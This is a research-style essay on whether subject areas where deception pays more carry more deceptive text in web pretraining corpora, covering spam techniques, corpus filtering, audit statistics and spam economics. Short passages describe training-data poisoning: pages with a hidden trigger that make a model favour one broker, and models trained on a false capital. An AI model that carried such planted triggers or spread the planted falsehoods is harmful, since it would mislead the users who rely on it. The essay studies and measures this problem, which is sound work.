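# Predicting which subject areas of web training data are most corrupted by deliberate deception

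## Search spam, web training data and the question

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of existing writing. The first and longest stage of this training uses a collection called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Some web pages are meant to deceive, such as those made to push a casino up the search results or to sell a remedy that does nothing. If such a page reaches the corpus, the model trains on it as it does on any other text.

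There is little reason to expect deceptive text to be spread evenly across subject areas (bodies of knowledge such as health or finance). Lying to someone choosing a loan is more likely to earn money than lying to someone reading about glaciers, so one might guess that training text about loans contains more deception. It is still unclear whether the gain from deceiving people in a subject area predicts how deceptive its training text is. Much of the evidence comes from search engines, whose operators were fighting deceptive pages long before anyone trained a language model on the web.

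### How search engines rank pages and how spammers exploit the ranking

A search engine uses a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and then ranks the saved pages for each query. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes this ranking as a combination of relevance, or how closely the words of the page match the words of the query, and importance, or the page's general popularity, judged mainly from links. The paper defines spamming as any deliberate act meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. A page can be spam by this definition even if everything on it is true. One of the paper's examples is a site that ranked second for "Kaiser pharmacy" and contained little except some term definitions, probably copied from a real dictionary.

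Relevance is the easier of the two to fake. Suppose the word "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page and occurs on 4 of the 40 pages in a collection. The simplified formula that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use multiplies the word's frequency on the page (6/30, or 0.2) by its rarity in the collection (40/4, or 10), giving the page a score of 2 for the query "apple". A spammer can't change the rarity, but typing the word six more times makes it 12 of 36 words and raises the score to 3.3. Variants of this technique, called keyword stuffing, include dumping whole dictionaries onto a page so that it matches obscure queries with few competitors, and weaving sales terms into copied news articles to hide the repetition.

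Links are harder to fake because other people control most of them. Google's PageRank, the best-known measure of a page's importance, gives every page a small fixed score. Each page then passes on 85 per cent of its total score, split equally among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page is worth more than a link from an obscure one. But a spammer's pages also receive the fixed score, and a link farm, a group of sites that link to one another to raise their rankings, concentrates those scores.

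Five sites are enough to show this. One is the target and the other four support it, no outside site links to any of them, and the fixed score is set to 1.

| Arrangement | Target's score | Each supporter's score |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Supporters link to the target | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| All five link to one another | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Supporters link to the target, which links back to all four | 15.9 | 4.4 |
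| The same, plus one link from the target to an outside site | 10.4 | 2.8 |

The fourth row follows from two equations. The target's score is t = 1 + 0.85 × 4x, where x is each supporter's score, and x = 1 + 0.85 × t/4. Solving them gives t = 4.4/0.2775, or about 15.9. The links back to the supporters keep the score circulating inside the farm, where it loses only 15 per cent at each step, whereas a link to an outside site would pass some of it out of the farm. With n supporters the target's score is (1 + 0.85n)/0.2775, so each additional site adds about 3.1 units and costs the spammer its registration and hosting. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that large farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier and became common as those costs fell.

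Spammers also get links from sites they do not own, by buying lapsed web addresses that old links still point to and by posting links in blog comments. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), observe that comment spammers do not expect people to click their links, since only crawlers need to follow them. A good deal of spam text was therefore never meant for human readers. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* traces the trade in links to 1999, when the company's founders published their paper on PageRank, its ranking method.

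Other techniques hide spam or multiply it. Cloaking means showing a search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another. The server recognises the crawler by its network address or by the name it sends when it requests a page. Hackers break into legitimate sites and add pages or invisible links, often cloaking them so that the owner doesn't notice. Content farms publish large numbers of near-worthless pages to appear in the results for as many queries as possible. Google now classes this as "scaled content abuse", and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* that the rule covers pages written by AI, by people or by both. The examples in Google's spam policies include discount drugs cloaked behind a travel page, casino content on a former elementary school's site, and sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site. Notably, Google often chose examples involving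 gambling, credit and medicine, though a handful of examples can't establish how common spam is in each subject.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina put spam at 10 to 15 per cent of web content in 2005. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13.8 per cent of 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl were spam. The pages were labelled by hand, and the search engine had already removed some spam from the collection. Both figures are about two decades old. Google now reports finding 40 billion spammy pages every day, but it gives no total from which to calculate a percentage.

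Links could also be used against spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, observed that reputable pages seldom link to spam, although spam often links to reputable pages. They examined 1,250 candidate sites by hand, kept 178 that had an identifiable institution behind them, and gave the fixed score only to those. The score then flowed along links as in PageRank, so a farm that cannot be reached by following links from a trusted site scores zero, however many sites its owner adds. They ranked 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled by August 2003, using both methods, and divided each ranking into 20 groups. Almost 20 per cent of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups held virtually none. One of the authors did the labelling, and more than a third of all sites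 had no incoming links, so the method could not tell good from bad among them. Even so, the experiment showed that reviewing a small number of sites by hand could remove much of the ranking advantage that a farm gave its owner.

### How developers make a pretraining corpus

Corpus building, like search, starts with a crawl, and most open corpora use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation updates about monthly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every later step. The developers extracted the text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, none later than 31 December 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then removed 84.6 per cent of these with simple rules, including a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length and on the share of symbols, checks for repetition and common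 spam phrases, and a test that kept only English. About two-thirds of the remaining 38.8 billion documents were exact copies of others. Removing those, and then near-copies and recurring boilerplate, left 9.7 billion.

Next they sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them within each topic using a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages so that developers can drop the low-scoring ones. Finally, they decided how much text to take from each topic and each source. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture was weighted heavily towards science and software. It contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76 per cent of them from Common Crawl. A subject area's share of the training set can therefore differ a lot from its share of the web.

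Other teams order the steps differently and set different thresholds. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first removed exact copies, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion, and rules and a scoring model reduced it to 23.2 billion. Their rules alone kept 34.2 billion documents, where the conventional versions would have kept 12.7 billion. The team had loosened the rules because the conventional ones removed mathematics and science along with low-quality text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence applied to crawls up to October 2025.

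Most of this filtering assesses form rather than factual accuracy. The CuraWeb scoring model filters on writing, coherence, completeness and safety. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a pipeline that does assess factual accuracy, lists two well-known open corpora, C4 and DCLM, as having no such check. A keyword-stuffed page and a fluent, well-organised lie therefore pose different problems for a corpus builder, and their chances of passing the filters should be considered separately.

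### Where the two systems meet and where they part

Search engines and corpus builders draw on the same web, and links influence both. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, writes that Common Crawl sets its crawling priorities by a measure called harmonic centrality, so it visits well-connected sites more often. Burns, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation and also in search optimisation, infers that these sites end up with more weight in training data. That inference is less secure than the description of the crawler, because developers who remove duplicates discard repeat captures of an unchanged page.

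A site's harmonic centrality is the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. The target of the five-site farm would score 4 if it were cut off from the rest of the web, while a site three links away from 90 million others would score 30 million. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* accordingly describes the measure as harder to game than PageRank, and Common Crawl (2017) listed reduced influence from spam among the measure's attributes when it published its first in-house map of links. However, Burns notes that a single link from a site deep in the web's core could raise a site's score more than dozens from isolated ones, and a spammer can get such a link through a hacked site or a lapsed address with old links.

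Search engines and trained models differ greatly in how deception can be corrected once somebody spots it. A search engine can demote or delist a site soon afterwards, and Google revises its defences continually. *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026) records that the company's September 2026 spam update finished in October. What a trained model learned from a page stays in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, until developers retrain or otherwise alter the model. Training data can also include old pages. CuraWeb draws on snapshots going back to 2013, so a corpus that developers assembled in 2026 may contain a page that search engines dropped in 2014. Chatbots that look things up as they answer also depend on current search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google made explicit in May 2026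 that its spam policies apply to AI-generated answers in search, but this does not change what a model has already learned from its training text.

### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that training text is more corrupted in subject areas where deceiving people pays more. A subject area's corruption is the share of its text in the final training set that somebody published to mislead readers, search engines or models, excluding honest errors. A spammer will keep adding sites to a farm as long as the extra rank earns more than the next site costs, so if a visitor looking for a mortgage is worth fifty times as much as one looking for a poem, the mortgage farm will grow larger. As hosting and writing become nearly free, however, spamming subjects that pay very little becomes worthwhile, and the differences between areas could narrow even as the total rises.

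A rival explanation is that the amount of deception left in a subject area depends more on filtering than on payoff. If 30 of every 100 pages published in a lucrative area are deceptive, and filters remove 27 of them and no honest pages, deceptive pages make up 3 of the remaining 73, or 4 per cent. A less lucrative area with 10 deceptive pages in 100 and no effective filter stays at 10 per cent. Combined text tests by Ntoulas and colleagues identified 86.2 per cent of the spam in their sample, so crude spam can be caught. But their study also shows that the two explanations can be hard to separate. About 70 per cent of the pages they sampled from .biz addresses were spam, against none from .edu. Commerce pays better than education, but .edu addresses are also restricted to educational institutions, while anyone could buy a .biz address. Defenders also presumably work hardest where spam pays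 best, which would weaken any simple correlation between payoff and the amount of deception that remains.

The other rival explanation is that motives besides money matter as much. Ntoulas and colleagues wrote of spammers driving traffic "for fun or profit", and the 2005 workshop on adversarial retrieval had both propaganda and link farms on its programme. A government or campaign that wants to change minds spends money on deception without expecting to earn it back, so advertising prices don't indicate how much effort it will make. The payoff hypothesis could count political influence as a payoff, but it is testable only if someone estimates the payoff beforehand, from something other than the corruption it is supposed to explain. If payoff means whatever a deceiver wants, every corrupted subject area must have been worth corrupting, and no finding could count against the hypothesis.

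## Deciding what counts as corrupted and measuring it

Testing the payoff hypothesis requires measuring the share of each subject area's training text that is adversarial, or meant to deceive. An auditor can rarely tell from the text alone why somebody wrote it, and counting pages can give a very different share from counting sites.

### Five kinds of adversarial text

Adversarial text comes in several kinds, each with an honest lookalike. The examples here are invented.

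| Kind | Adversarial example | Honest lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Junk text | Strings of casino terms that exist only to rank in search | A broken or half-finished page |
| False claims | A seller's article saying that a supplement cures diabetes | A medical page that has gone out of date |
| Planted links or contact details | A bank "helpline" number that reaches a fraudster | A number that the bank has since changed |
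| One-sided promotion | A loan review that hides who paid for it | A satisfied customer's review |
| Text with a hidden trigger | Pages written so that a model recommends one broker whenever an odd phrase appears | An odd phrase that happens to recur near one firm's name |

The kinds can overlap, but they need separate counts because a test for one will often miss another. A test for false sentences, for example, would miss a page that misleads without them. Writing can also be opinionated without misleading anyone. In an experiment described in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), annotators labelled French articles separately for propaganda, exaggeration, false information and eight other features. They called none of the mainstream articles false but about 20 per cent of them subjective. A test that treated a subjective tone as a sign of deception would therefore have flagged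 those subjective articles.

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the chosen phrase appears, while a false claim can surface anywhere the model uses the affected fact. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports training models on a false capital city and comparing their answers to direct questions with their choices in a guessing game. A model could favour the false capital on every direct question but pick it in only a minority of games. After truthful retraining, the models gave the correct answer again but still played at close to chance. Questioning a trained model is therefore a poor substitute for examining its training data.

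Honest error is the hardest thing to exclude. The sentence about the supplement is adversarial on the seller's site and an honest mistake on the blog of a customer who believed it, although a model may learn the same thing from both. The distinction still matters because the hypothesis predicts where people will lie, not where they will be mistaken. To judge intent, an auditor needs evidence from outside the text, such as who owns the site, whether it cloaks its pages, or whether the same article appears under dozens of names. Often there won't be any. If 1 per cent of pages are clearly deliberate deception and another 3 per cent are false for unknown reasons, reporting a range of 1 to 4 per cent is more honest than guessing at motives.

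### Pages, tokens, sites or claims

Suppose a small subject area has two honest sites with 900 pages in total, each 1,500 tokens long, and eight adversarial sites with 100 pages in total, each 300 tokens long. The honest pages make 499 different claims, while the adversarial pages all repeat one false claim. Adversarial text then accounts for 80 per cent of the sites, 10 per cent of the pages, 2 per cent of the tokens and 0.2 per cent of the different claims.

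Site counts are the easiest measure to inflate. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an AI-driven influence campaign that used 84 sites impersonating other outlets. An auditor could count those sites as 84 deceivers or as one. Site counts also give most of the weight to very small sites. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. Claim counts ignore repetition, which is much of what a spammer pays for.

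Tokens are the best unit for the corruption rate because models train on them. The image-sharing company Pinterest uses similar reasoning when it measures rule-breaking content by its share of views, since one post may reach millions of people and another nobody. If developers give a subject area more weight in the training mixture and scale up all its text equally, the area contributes more to the corruption of the whole corpus, but its own corruption rate stays the same.

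### The corruption rate

For a given subject area, let A be the number of adversarial pages that people publish and H the number of honest ones. Let s and h be their survival rates, the shares that pass crawling, text extraction and filtering into the training set. Then

corruption rate = A·s / (A·s + H·h)

In an invented example, an area has A = 10 and H = 90, and 2 per cent of its adversarial pages and 10 per cent of its honest pages survive. The training set then contains 0.2 adversarial pages for every 9 honest ones, a corruption rate of 2.2 per cent. If both kinds survived equally often, the rate would be 10 per cent, the same as on the web. Multiplying each term by the average length of its pages gives the rate in tokens. If the adversarial pages are a third as long as the honest ones, the rate falls from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent.

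Written as odds, the formula gives the ratio of adversarial to honest text in the training set as (A/H) × (s/h), which in the example is 1/9 × 1/5, or 1 to 45. A higher payoff should raise A/H, but filtering changes s/h and can cancel that effect. Filtering can also increase the share of adversarial text. If fluent lies survived twice as often as honest pages, that share would be 18 per cent in the example, compared with 10 per cent on the web. An auditor therefore needs to measure the text both before and after filtering to tell whether the payoff hypothesis failed at publication or filtering hid its effect.

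### Sorting text by subject

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article or product page. They defined the categories, had a very large language model label 100,000 pages, and trained a small classifier to imitate it. On test pages the classifier chose the same topic as the large model 93.5 per cent of the time, and 87.1 per cent in its worst topic. These figures leave out the 14 per cent of pages on which the large model was less than 75 per cent confident, so agreement across all pages is probably lower.

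For testing the payoff hypothesis, how the topics divide up the web may matter more than the classifier's mistakes. WebOrganizer files gambling under Games, with video games and board games, and health insurance under Finance & Business. If gambling made up a tenth of Games, and 30 per cent of it were adversarial compared with 1 per cent of the rest, the rate for Games as a whole would be 3.9 per cent. A comparison of the 24 topics would then hide gambling, an area where the hypothesis makes one of its sharpest predictions.

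In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled by topic and format, the Spam / Ads format made up 2.2 per cent of tokens. That share fell to 0.5 per cent after filtering with one quality classifier and to 1.4 per cent with another. Every page has both labels, so anyone can calculate each topic's Spam / Ads share from the released data. This would be a useful measure of junk text but a poor measure of corruption, because the format includes honest short advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose, and a well-written lie would probably be classed as a personal blog or news. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture factual errors.

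Another labelled corpus, *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), does include a measure of accuracy. Each of its 23.6 billion Common Crawl pages has a subject code modelled on library classification and one of five grades of "technical correctness", from technically flawed to exceptionally correct. Anyone could use these labels to compare the share of flawed pages in medicine with the share in economics. The team instead used them to pick out good pages on medicine and mathematics.

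However, the comparison would rest on weak labels. The team measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On random pages, three large open models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 for correctness against two reference models, among the lowest results for any of the 12 categories. The small model that labelled the whole corpus scored 0.72, but this was also measured against other language models. Six people labelled pages in a separate check of subject, format, reasoning depth and education level, but not correctness. Even a perfect correctness label would group fraud with honest error and miss promotion that is misleading but accurate, so it could rank subject areas by how unreliable they are but not by how much deliberate deception has corrupted them.

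### Ways to audit a corpus

The easiest audit is to compare the corpus with a blocklist of known bad sites. This suits a documented network like the 84 impersonating sites. But many corpus builders already apply blocklists, so an audit may find few bad sites only because the builder and auditor used similar lists. Blocklists also miss pages that hackers add to reputable sites, and nobody can review 14.7 million small sites by hand.

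An auditor who knows what text to look for can use a searchable index. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. Their index lists the documents that contain each word and the positions where it occurs. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for typing errors averaged about 3.5 seconds on the German text. A Bloom filter is more compact and can show that a word is absent from a corpus, but it can't locate the pages that contain a word.

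The team also searched 3 of the 95 sections of an English corpus of educational pages for misinformation phrases that ChatGPT had written. Of the top five exact matches for "vaccines cause autism", one asserted the claim, one answered "No", and three concerned court cases about it. Other search settings match more loosely. A loose search for several words returns pages containing any one of them, and a search for the derogatory term "transtrenders" also returned results about an investment firm called Transtrend. Hit counts therefore don't measure corruption rates, and someone has to read the hits to see which ones assert the false claim.

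Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue for indexing everything because earlier audits covered only small samples, one of them about 1 per cent of Common Crawl's files, and could have missed rare clusters of harmful text. This is a good argument for finding every copy of a fraudster's phone number, but a weaker one for estimating a rate, since a few thousand randomly chosen pages can be enough. An index also depends on the list of things to search for. Fact-checkers' records provide one, and *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on a collection of 236,954 of them. But fact-checkers choose newsworthy claims, so the list probably covers elections better than payday loans, and a comparison of subject areas based on it would partly measure what fact-checkers choose to check.

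When developers keep a corpus private, outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as a base model's ability to recite a false article or the token statistics that *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses on open Chinese text. Such evidence can show that the corpus contained certain text, but not how much of the corpus that text made up.

An auditor who wants to estimate the rate of corruption needs a random sample and a way to label it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. One model gives each item a risk score, and the system samples high-scoring items more often. A language model then labels the sampled items, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The calculation weights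 each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling high-scoring items doesn't inflate the estimate. The same sample yields separate estimates by country or content age, and a corpus auditor could break results down by subject area in the same way.

Model labels need checking against human ones. *Propaganda Forensics* calls its prevalence figures approximate because they come from a single model that nobody had tested against human judgement. High accuracy on a test set is also only limited evidence that a model's labels are reliable. A model in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* distinguished propaganda from regular articles with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but the paper warns that some of the propaganda may be machine-written and that the model may have overfitted to this.

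Human annotators also disagree. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators reviewed 385 machine-written misinformation texts. They judged that most of the texts kept the intended false fact, but their agreement was only fair to low. According to the paper, the boundaries between types of misinformation can be ambiguous. Hojel and colleagues found that each of their six annotators agreed more with the language models than with the other annotators. Pinterest uses the majority vote of three human labels as its standard. It would probably also help to ask simpler questions, such as whether a page contains a false claim or hides who paid for it, and work out the type of deception afterwards.

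### Sample size and labelling error

If 2 per cent of the pages in a subject area are corrupted, an auditor who wants an estimate within half a percentage point of the true rate 19 times out of 20 must sample 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² pages, or about 3,000. Sampling all 24 WebOrganizer topics this way would take about 72,000 pages. Even then, the estimates for two topics near 2 per cent would have to differ by about 0.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

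Pinterest's approach of sampling risky items more often can reduce this. Suppose a risk score marks 50,000 of a million pages as suspicious. The auditor reads 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest, and finds 300 adversarial pages in the first group and 5 in the second. The estimated share of adversarial pages is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or 2.0%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 3,900 pages chosen at random from the full million.

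These calculations assume that the auditor draws each page separately. Reading ten pages from each of 300 sites also gives 3,000 pages, but if all the pages on a site are alike, the sample gives only as much information as 300 separately drawn pages, and the margin of error grows from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with comments on scientific papers by repeatedly resampling whole papers to see how much the estimate varies. A corpus auditor could resample whole sites or, where the owner is known, whole networks of sites.

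Labelling errors can distort the estimated rate of corruption more than a small sample does. Suppose a labeller flags 80 per cent of adversarial pages (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 per cent of honest pages unflagged (its specificity). If 2 per cent of 1,000 pages are adversarial, it flags 16 of those 20 pages and 49 of the 980 honest ones. The estimated rate is then 6.5 per cent, and about three in four of the flagged pages are honest.

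If both error rates are known, the auditor can undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The reported rate equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

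Here the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2 per cent again. The correction matters much less when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a labeller with very similar error rates, and the correction moved its result only from 26.1 to 26.5 per cent.

At low rates the correction depends heavily on the specificity. The same 6.5 per cent reading implies a true rate of 0.7 per cent if the specificity is 94 per cent, and 3.3 per cent if it is 96 per cent. A reading below the false-alarm rate produces a negative estimate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 hand-checked honest pages, more than twice as many as the auditor would need to estimate the true rate by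 hand.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the rate that people find in a hand-labelled sample and uses the model only to adjust it. If the model flags a larger share of pages in that sample than in the whole corpus, the sample was probably more corrupted than average, so the method lowers the estimate. With the labeller in this example, the adjustment would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than a fifth. Using a better labeller would help far more. With 99.9 per cent specificity and the same sensitivity, the uncorrected reading would be 1.7 per cent. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate on reducing false alarms. They calculate that when 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all flags wrong.

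Missed cases are a bigger concern with fluent lies, which a labeller may rarely catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in a set of AI agents' conversations and reported none in one batch. The paper concludes that a near-zero reading from such a judge is no evidence of the true rate. An audit that finds almost no deception in health text may likewise have used a labeller that can't recognise it.

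Labelling errors also affect comparisons between subject areas. If the labeller's error rates are the same in every area, the measured differences shrink but keep their direction. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows that the gap between two groups is then multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75. True rates of 2 and 6 per cent would appear as 6.5 and 9.5 per cent, so a threefold difference would look like a roughly 1.5-fold one.

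The labeller's error rates are unlikely to be equal across subject areas, however, because an honest page selling loans looks more like spam than an honest page about glaciers does. Suppose the true rate of corruption is 2 per cent in both areas and the labeller's sensitivity is 80 per cent in both, but its specificity is 90 per cent on loans and 99 per cent on glaciers. It will report 11.4 per cent for loans and 2.6 per cent for glaciers. The payoff hypothesis will appear to be supported, although the difference comes entirely from honest loan pages wrongly labelled as corrupted. The remedy is to measure the error rates separately in each subject area, on pages from the same random sample. With a labeller this weak, that would take so much hand-checking that the auditor would do better to estimate each area's corruption rate from the human labels and use the labeller to choose which pages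 people read.

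## Estimating what deception pays in each subject area

An independent estimate of what deception pays, for a page or a group of sites with one owner, can start from a short formula:

expected profit = visitors × chance that a visitor yields money × money per success − production cost − expected penalty

Suppose a misleading page about mortgages draws 10,000 visitors, and 2 per cent of them click on an ad that pays $1 per click. The page earns $200. Suppose also that it cost $50 to write and host, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that a search engine will detect it and its owner will lose $300 in business. The expected profit is $200 − $50 − $30, or $120.

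Published figures give rough estimates of most of these quantities. The number of visitors depends on how often people search for a term and how high the page ranks. For advertising, the money per success is roughly the cost per click, which is what an advertiser pays for one click on a search ad. For goods, it is the price multiplied by the affiliate commission, the share of a sale that goes to whoever brought in the customer. For outright fraud, the nearest equivalent is the losses that victims report, although these leave out victims who never noticed and include frauds that began with a phone call. The expected penalty is the hardest to estimate. It can be a lost search ranking, a closed bank account, a fine or, rarely, a prison sentence, and the people penalized seldom publish their financial records.

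### Ads and fake antivirus software

Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011), in *Fashion Crimes*, put numbers into a formula of this kind. For nine months they ran automated searches on Google and Yahoo for terms that were trending, and used a classifier to pick out ad-filled sites, which have little original content and exist to show advertisements. Earlier research had found that 43 per cent of users click on the first search result and 17 per cent on the second. From such rates and each site's ranking, they estimated that trending searches sent ad-filled sites 4.28 million visits a month. In cents, the average visit was then worth

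(94% × 2% × 97) + (53% × 0.529) + (33% × 2% × 26.5) = 2.28

Each pair of brackets covers one kind of advertising, and many sites used more than one. Sites with pay-per-click ads received 94 per cent of the visits, and an assumed 2 per cent of visitors clicked, at 97 cents a click. Sites with banner ads received 53 per cent and earned about half a cent per visit, whether or not the visitor clicked. Sites with affiliate links received 33 per cent, and a click there earned 26.5 cents on average, since only some of those who clicked bought anything. At 2.28 cents each, the visits brought in about $98,000 a month, 80 per cent of it from pay-per-click ads.

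Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. The 2 per cent came from a Google employee's remark about ads in general, and Moore and colleagues expected the true rate to be higher on pages crammed with ads. The 97 cents may be too high, because it is the price for each category's most popular searches. Weighting the paper's average price for each category by that category's share of trending terms gives about 46 cents, which would reduce the total to about $56,000. The sites also had costs. If Google's 32 per cent fee applied to all the pay-per-click income, the fee would be $25,000 a month, and servers for the largest group of linked sites would have cost up to $21,700.

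Trending searches also led to pages that displayed a false virus warning and offered to sell software to remove the virus. Moore and colleagues estimated that malicious pages not yet flagged by Google's blocklist received 48,975 visits a month, and assumed that all of these pages sold fake antivirus software. Records from three such businesses showed that 2.16 per cent of the people shown the warning paid, at an average of $58. Multiplying the three numbers gives $61,356 a month, or $1.25 a visit, which is 55 times what the ad-filled sites earned per visit. Costs were also lower, since a hacked server sold for at most $25, while the ad-filled sites rented theirs for $140 a month. The estimate doesn't subtract anything for the risk of arrest, which Moore and colleagues call negligible in many countries.

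For ad-filled sites, the more likely penalty was a lower ranking. After Google changed its ranking method in February 2011 to remove low-quality results, estimated visits to these sites fell by 31 per cent and their monthly revenue fell from $106,000 to $74,000. Moore and colleagues warn that such a change could make malicious software more attractive by comparison, because it earns $1.25 a visit and so can be profitable with much less traffic.

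### Who pays whom

Advertisers may fund spammers without knowing it. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Spam Double-Funnel* (2007), describe a search for "cheap ticket" in which three of the top ten results were spam pages carrying ads for Orbitz, a reputable travel company. When they clicked the ads, the browser passed through a small range of network addresses, then through LookSmart, a company that places ads on other firms' sites, before reaching Orbitz. Money flows the other way. Advertisers pay syndicators such as LookSmart, which buy traffic from aggregators that pool clicks from many sources, and the aggregators pay the spammers. The business was concentrated in the middle of this chain, where three syndicators appeared in 59 per cent of the chains traced for one set of searches and 68 per cent for another.

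Wang and colleagues describe millions of doorway pages, which spammers made to rank in search results. These pages fetched their ads from only hundreds or thousands of other sites. Web crawlers collect the doorway pages, so the amount of deceptive text in a subject area depends on how many pages spammers need to make their money as well as on how much money there is to make.

The payoff can also disappear while the text remains. Of the 15 advertisers that appeared most often on the spam pages in the first set of searches, ten sold ringtones, a trade that has since almost vanished. Estimates should therefore use the payoff at the time people wrote the text, which may be more than a decade ago for a corpus built from old crawls.

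Selling goods takes more partners than showing ads. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam email and bought products from the sites behind them. One email led to Pharmacy Express, a shop with a web address registered in Russia, a server in Brazil and a bank in Azerbaijan, which sent its pills from India. The spammer usually only advertises, for a commission of 30 to 50 per cent. A new web address could cost less than a dollar and hosting as little as $30 a month. Bank accounts were much harder to replace, because three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods in the study and opening a new account took days or weeks. Losing a bank was therefore probably the most effective penalty for a drug seller, but it wouldn't affect a site that sells nothing.

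Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often visitors try to buy. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. About 347.6 million emails produced 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. Sending the emails would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate, so Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves and paying only to maintain the network. They caution against applying their rates to other campaigns. People who reach a pharmacy through a search are presumably also more interested in buying than people who receive spam.

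The fullest accounts come from records that hackers leaked during a feud between rival drug sellers. The records cover three programmes that recruited affiliates to advertise for them. *PharmaLeaks* (2012), by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed over $185 million of the programmes' sales. One programme, RX-Promotion, took $7.8 million in seven months of 2010. It spent 38 per cent of that on commissions, 18 per cent on drugs and shipping, and 13 per cent on payment processing, and kept 16 per cent as profit. Fines came to 1.4 per cent, and web addresses and servers together to 2.3 per cent. These sums are small beside the commissions, which suggests that affiliates paid most of the cost of making spam pages out of their share.

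The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 per cent of revenue. In GlavMed, whose affiliates mostly used search engines, the median affiliate earned $292 a year. The highest earner across the programmes made about $4.6 million from web advertising. Many people were evidently willing to advertise for almost nothing, perhaps because they hoped to join the few at the top. If so, there could be more spam text than average profits would justify.

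The leaked records also suggest that not all this money came from lying to customers. Repeat orders made up 27 per cent of revenue at GlavMed and 38 per cent at its sister programme SpamIt, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that customers were satisfied. The affiliates deceived search engines and email filters, but many buyers got the pills they had paid for. Sales revenue is therefore a better guide to how much search spam a subject attracts than to how many false claims it attracts.

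The table puts the three ways of earning on the same scale.

| Way of earning | Chance of success per visit | Money per success | Money per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-click ads | 2% | $0.97 | $19 |
| Drug sales, at a 40% commission | 0.27% | $39 | $104 |
| Fake antivirus software | 2.16% | $58 | $1,253 |

### Ranking subject areas by cost per click

Cost per click is the easiest of these figures to find for many subjects at once. Moore and colleagues list it for 27 search categories. Putting some of those prices into their revenue equation gives the following estimates for an ad-filled site.

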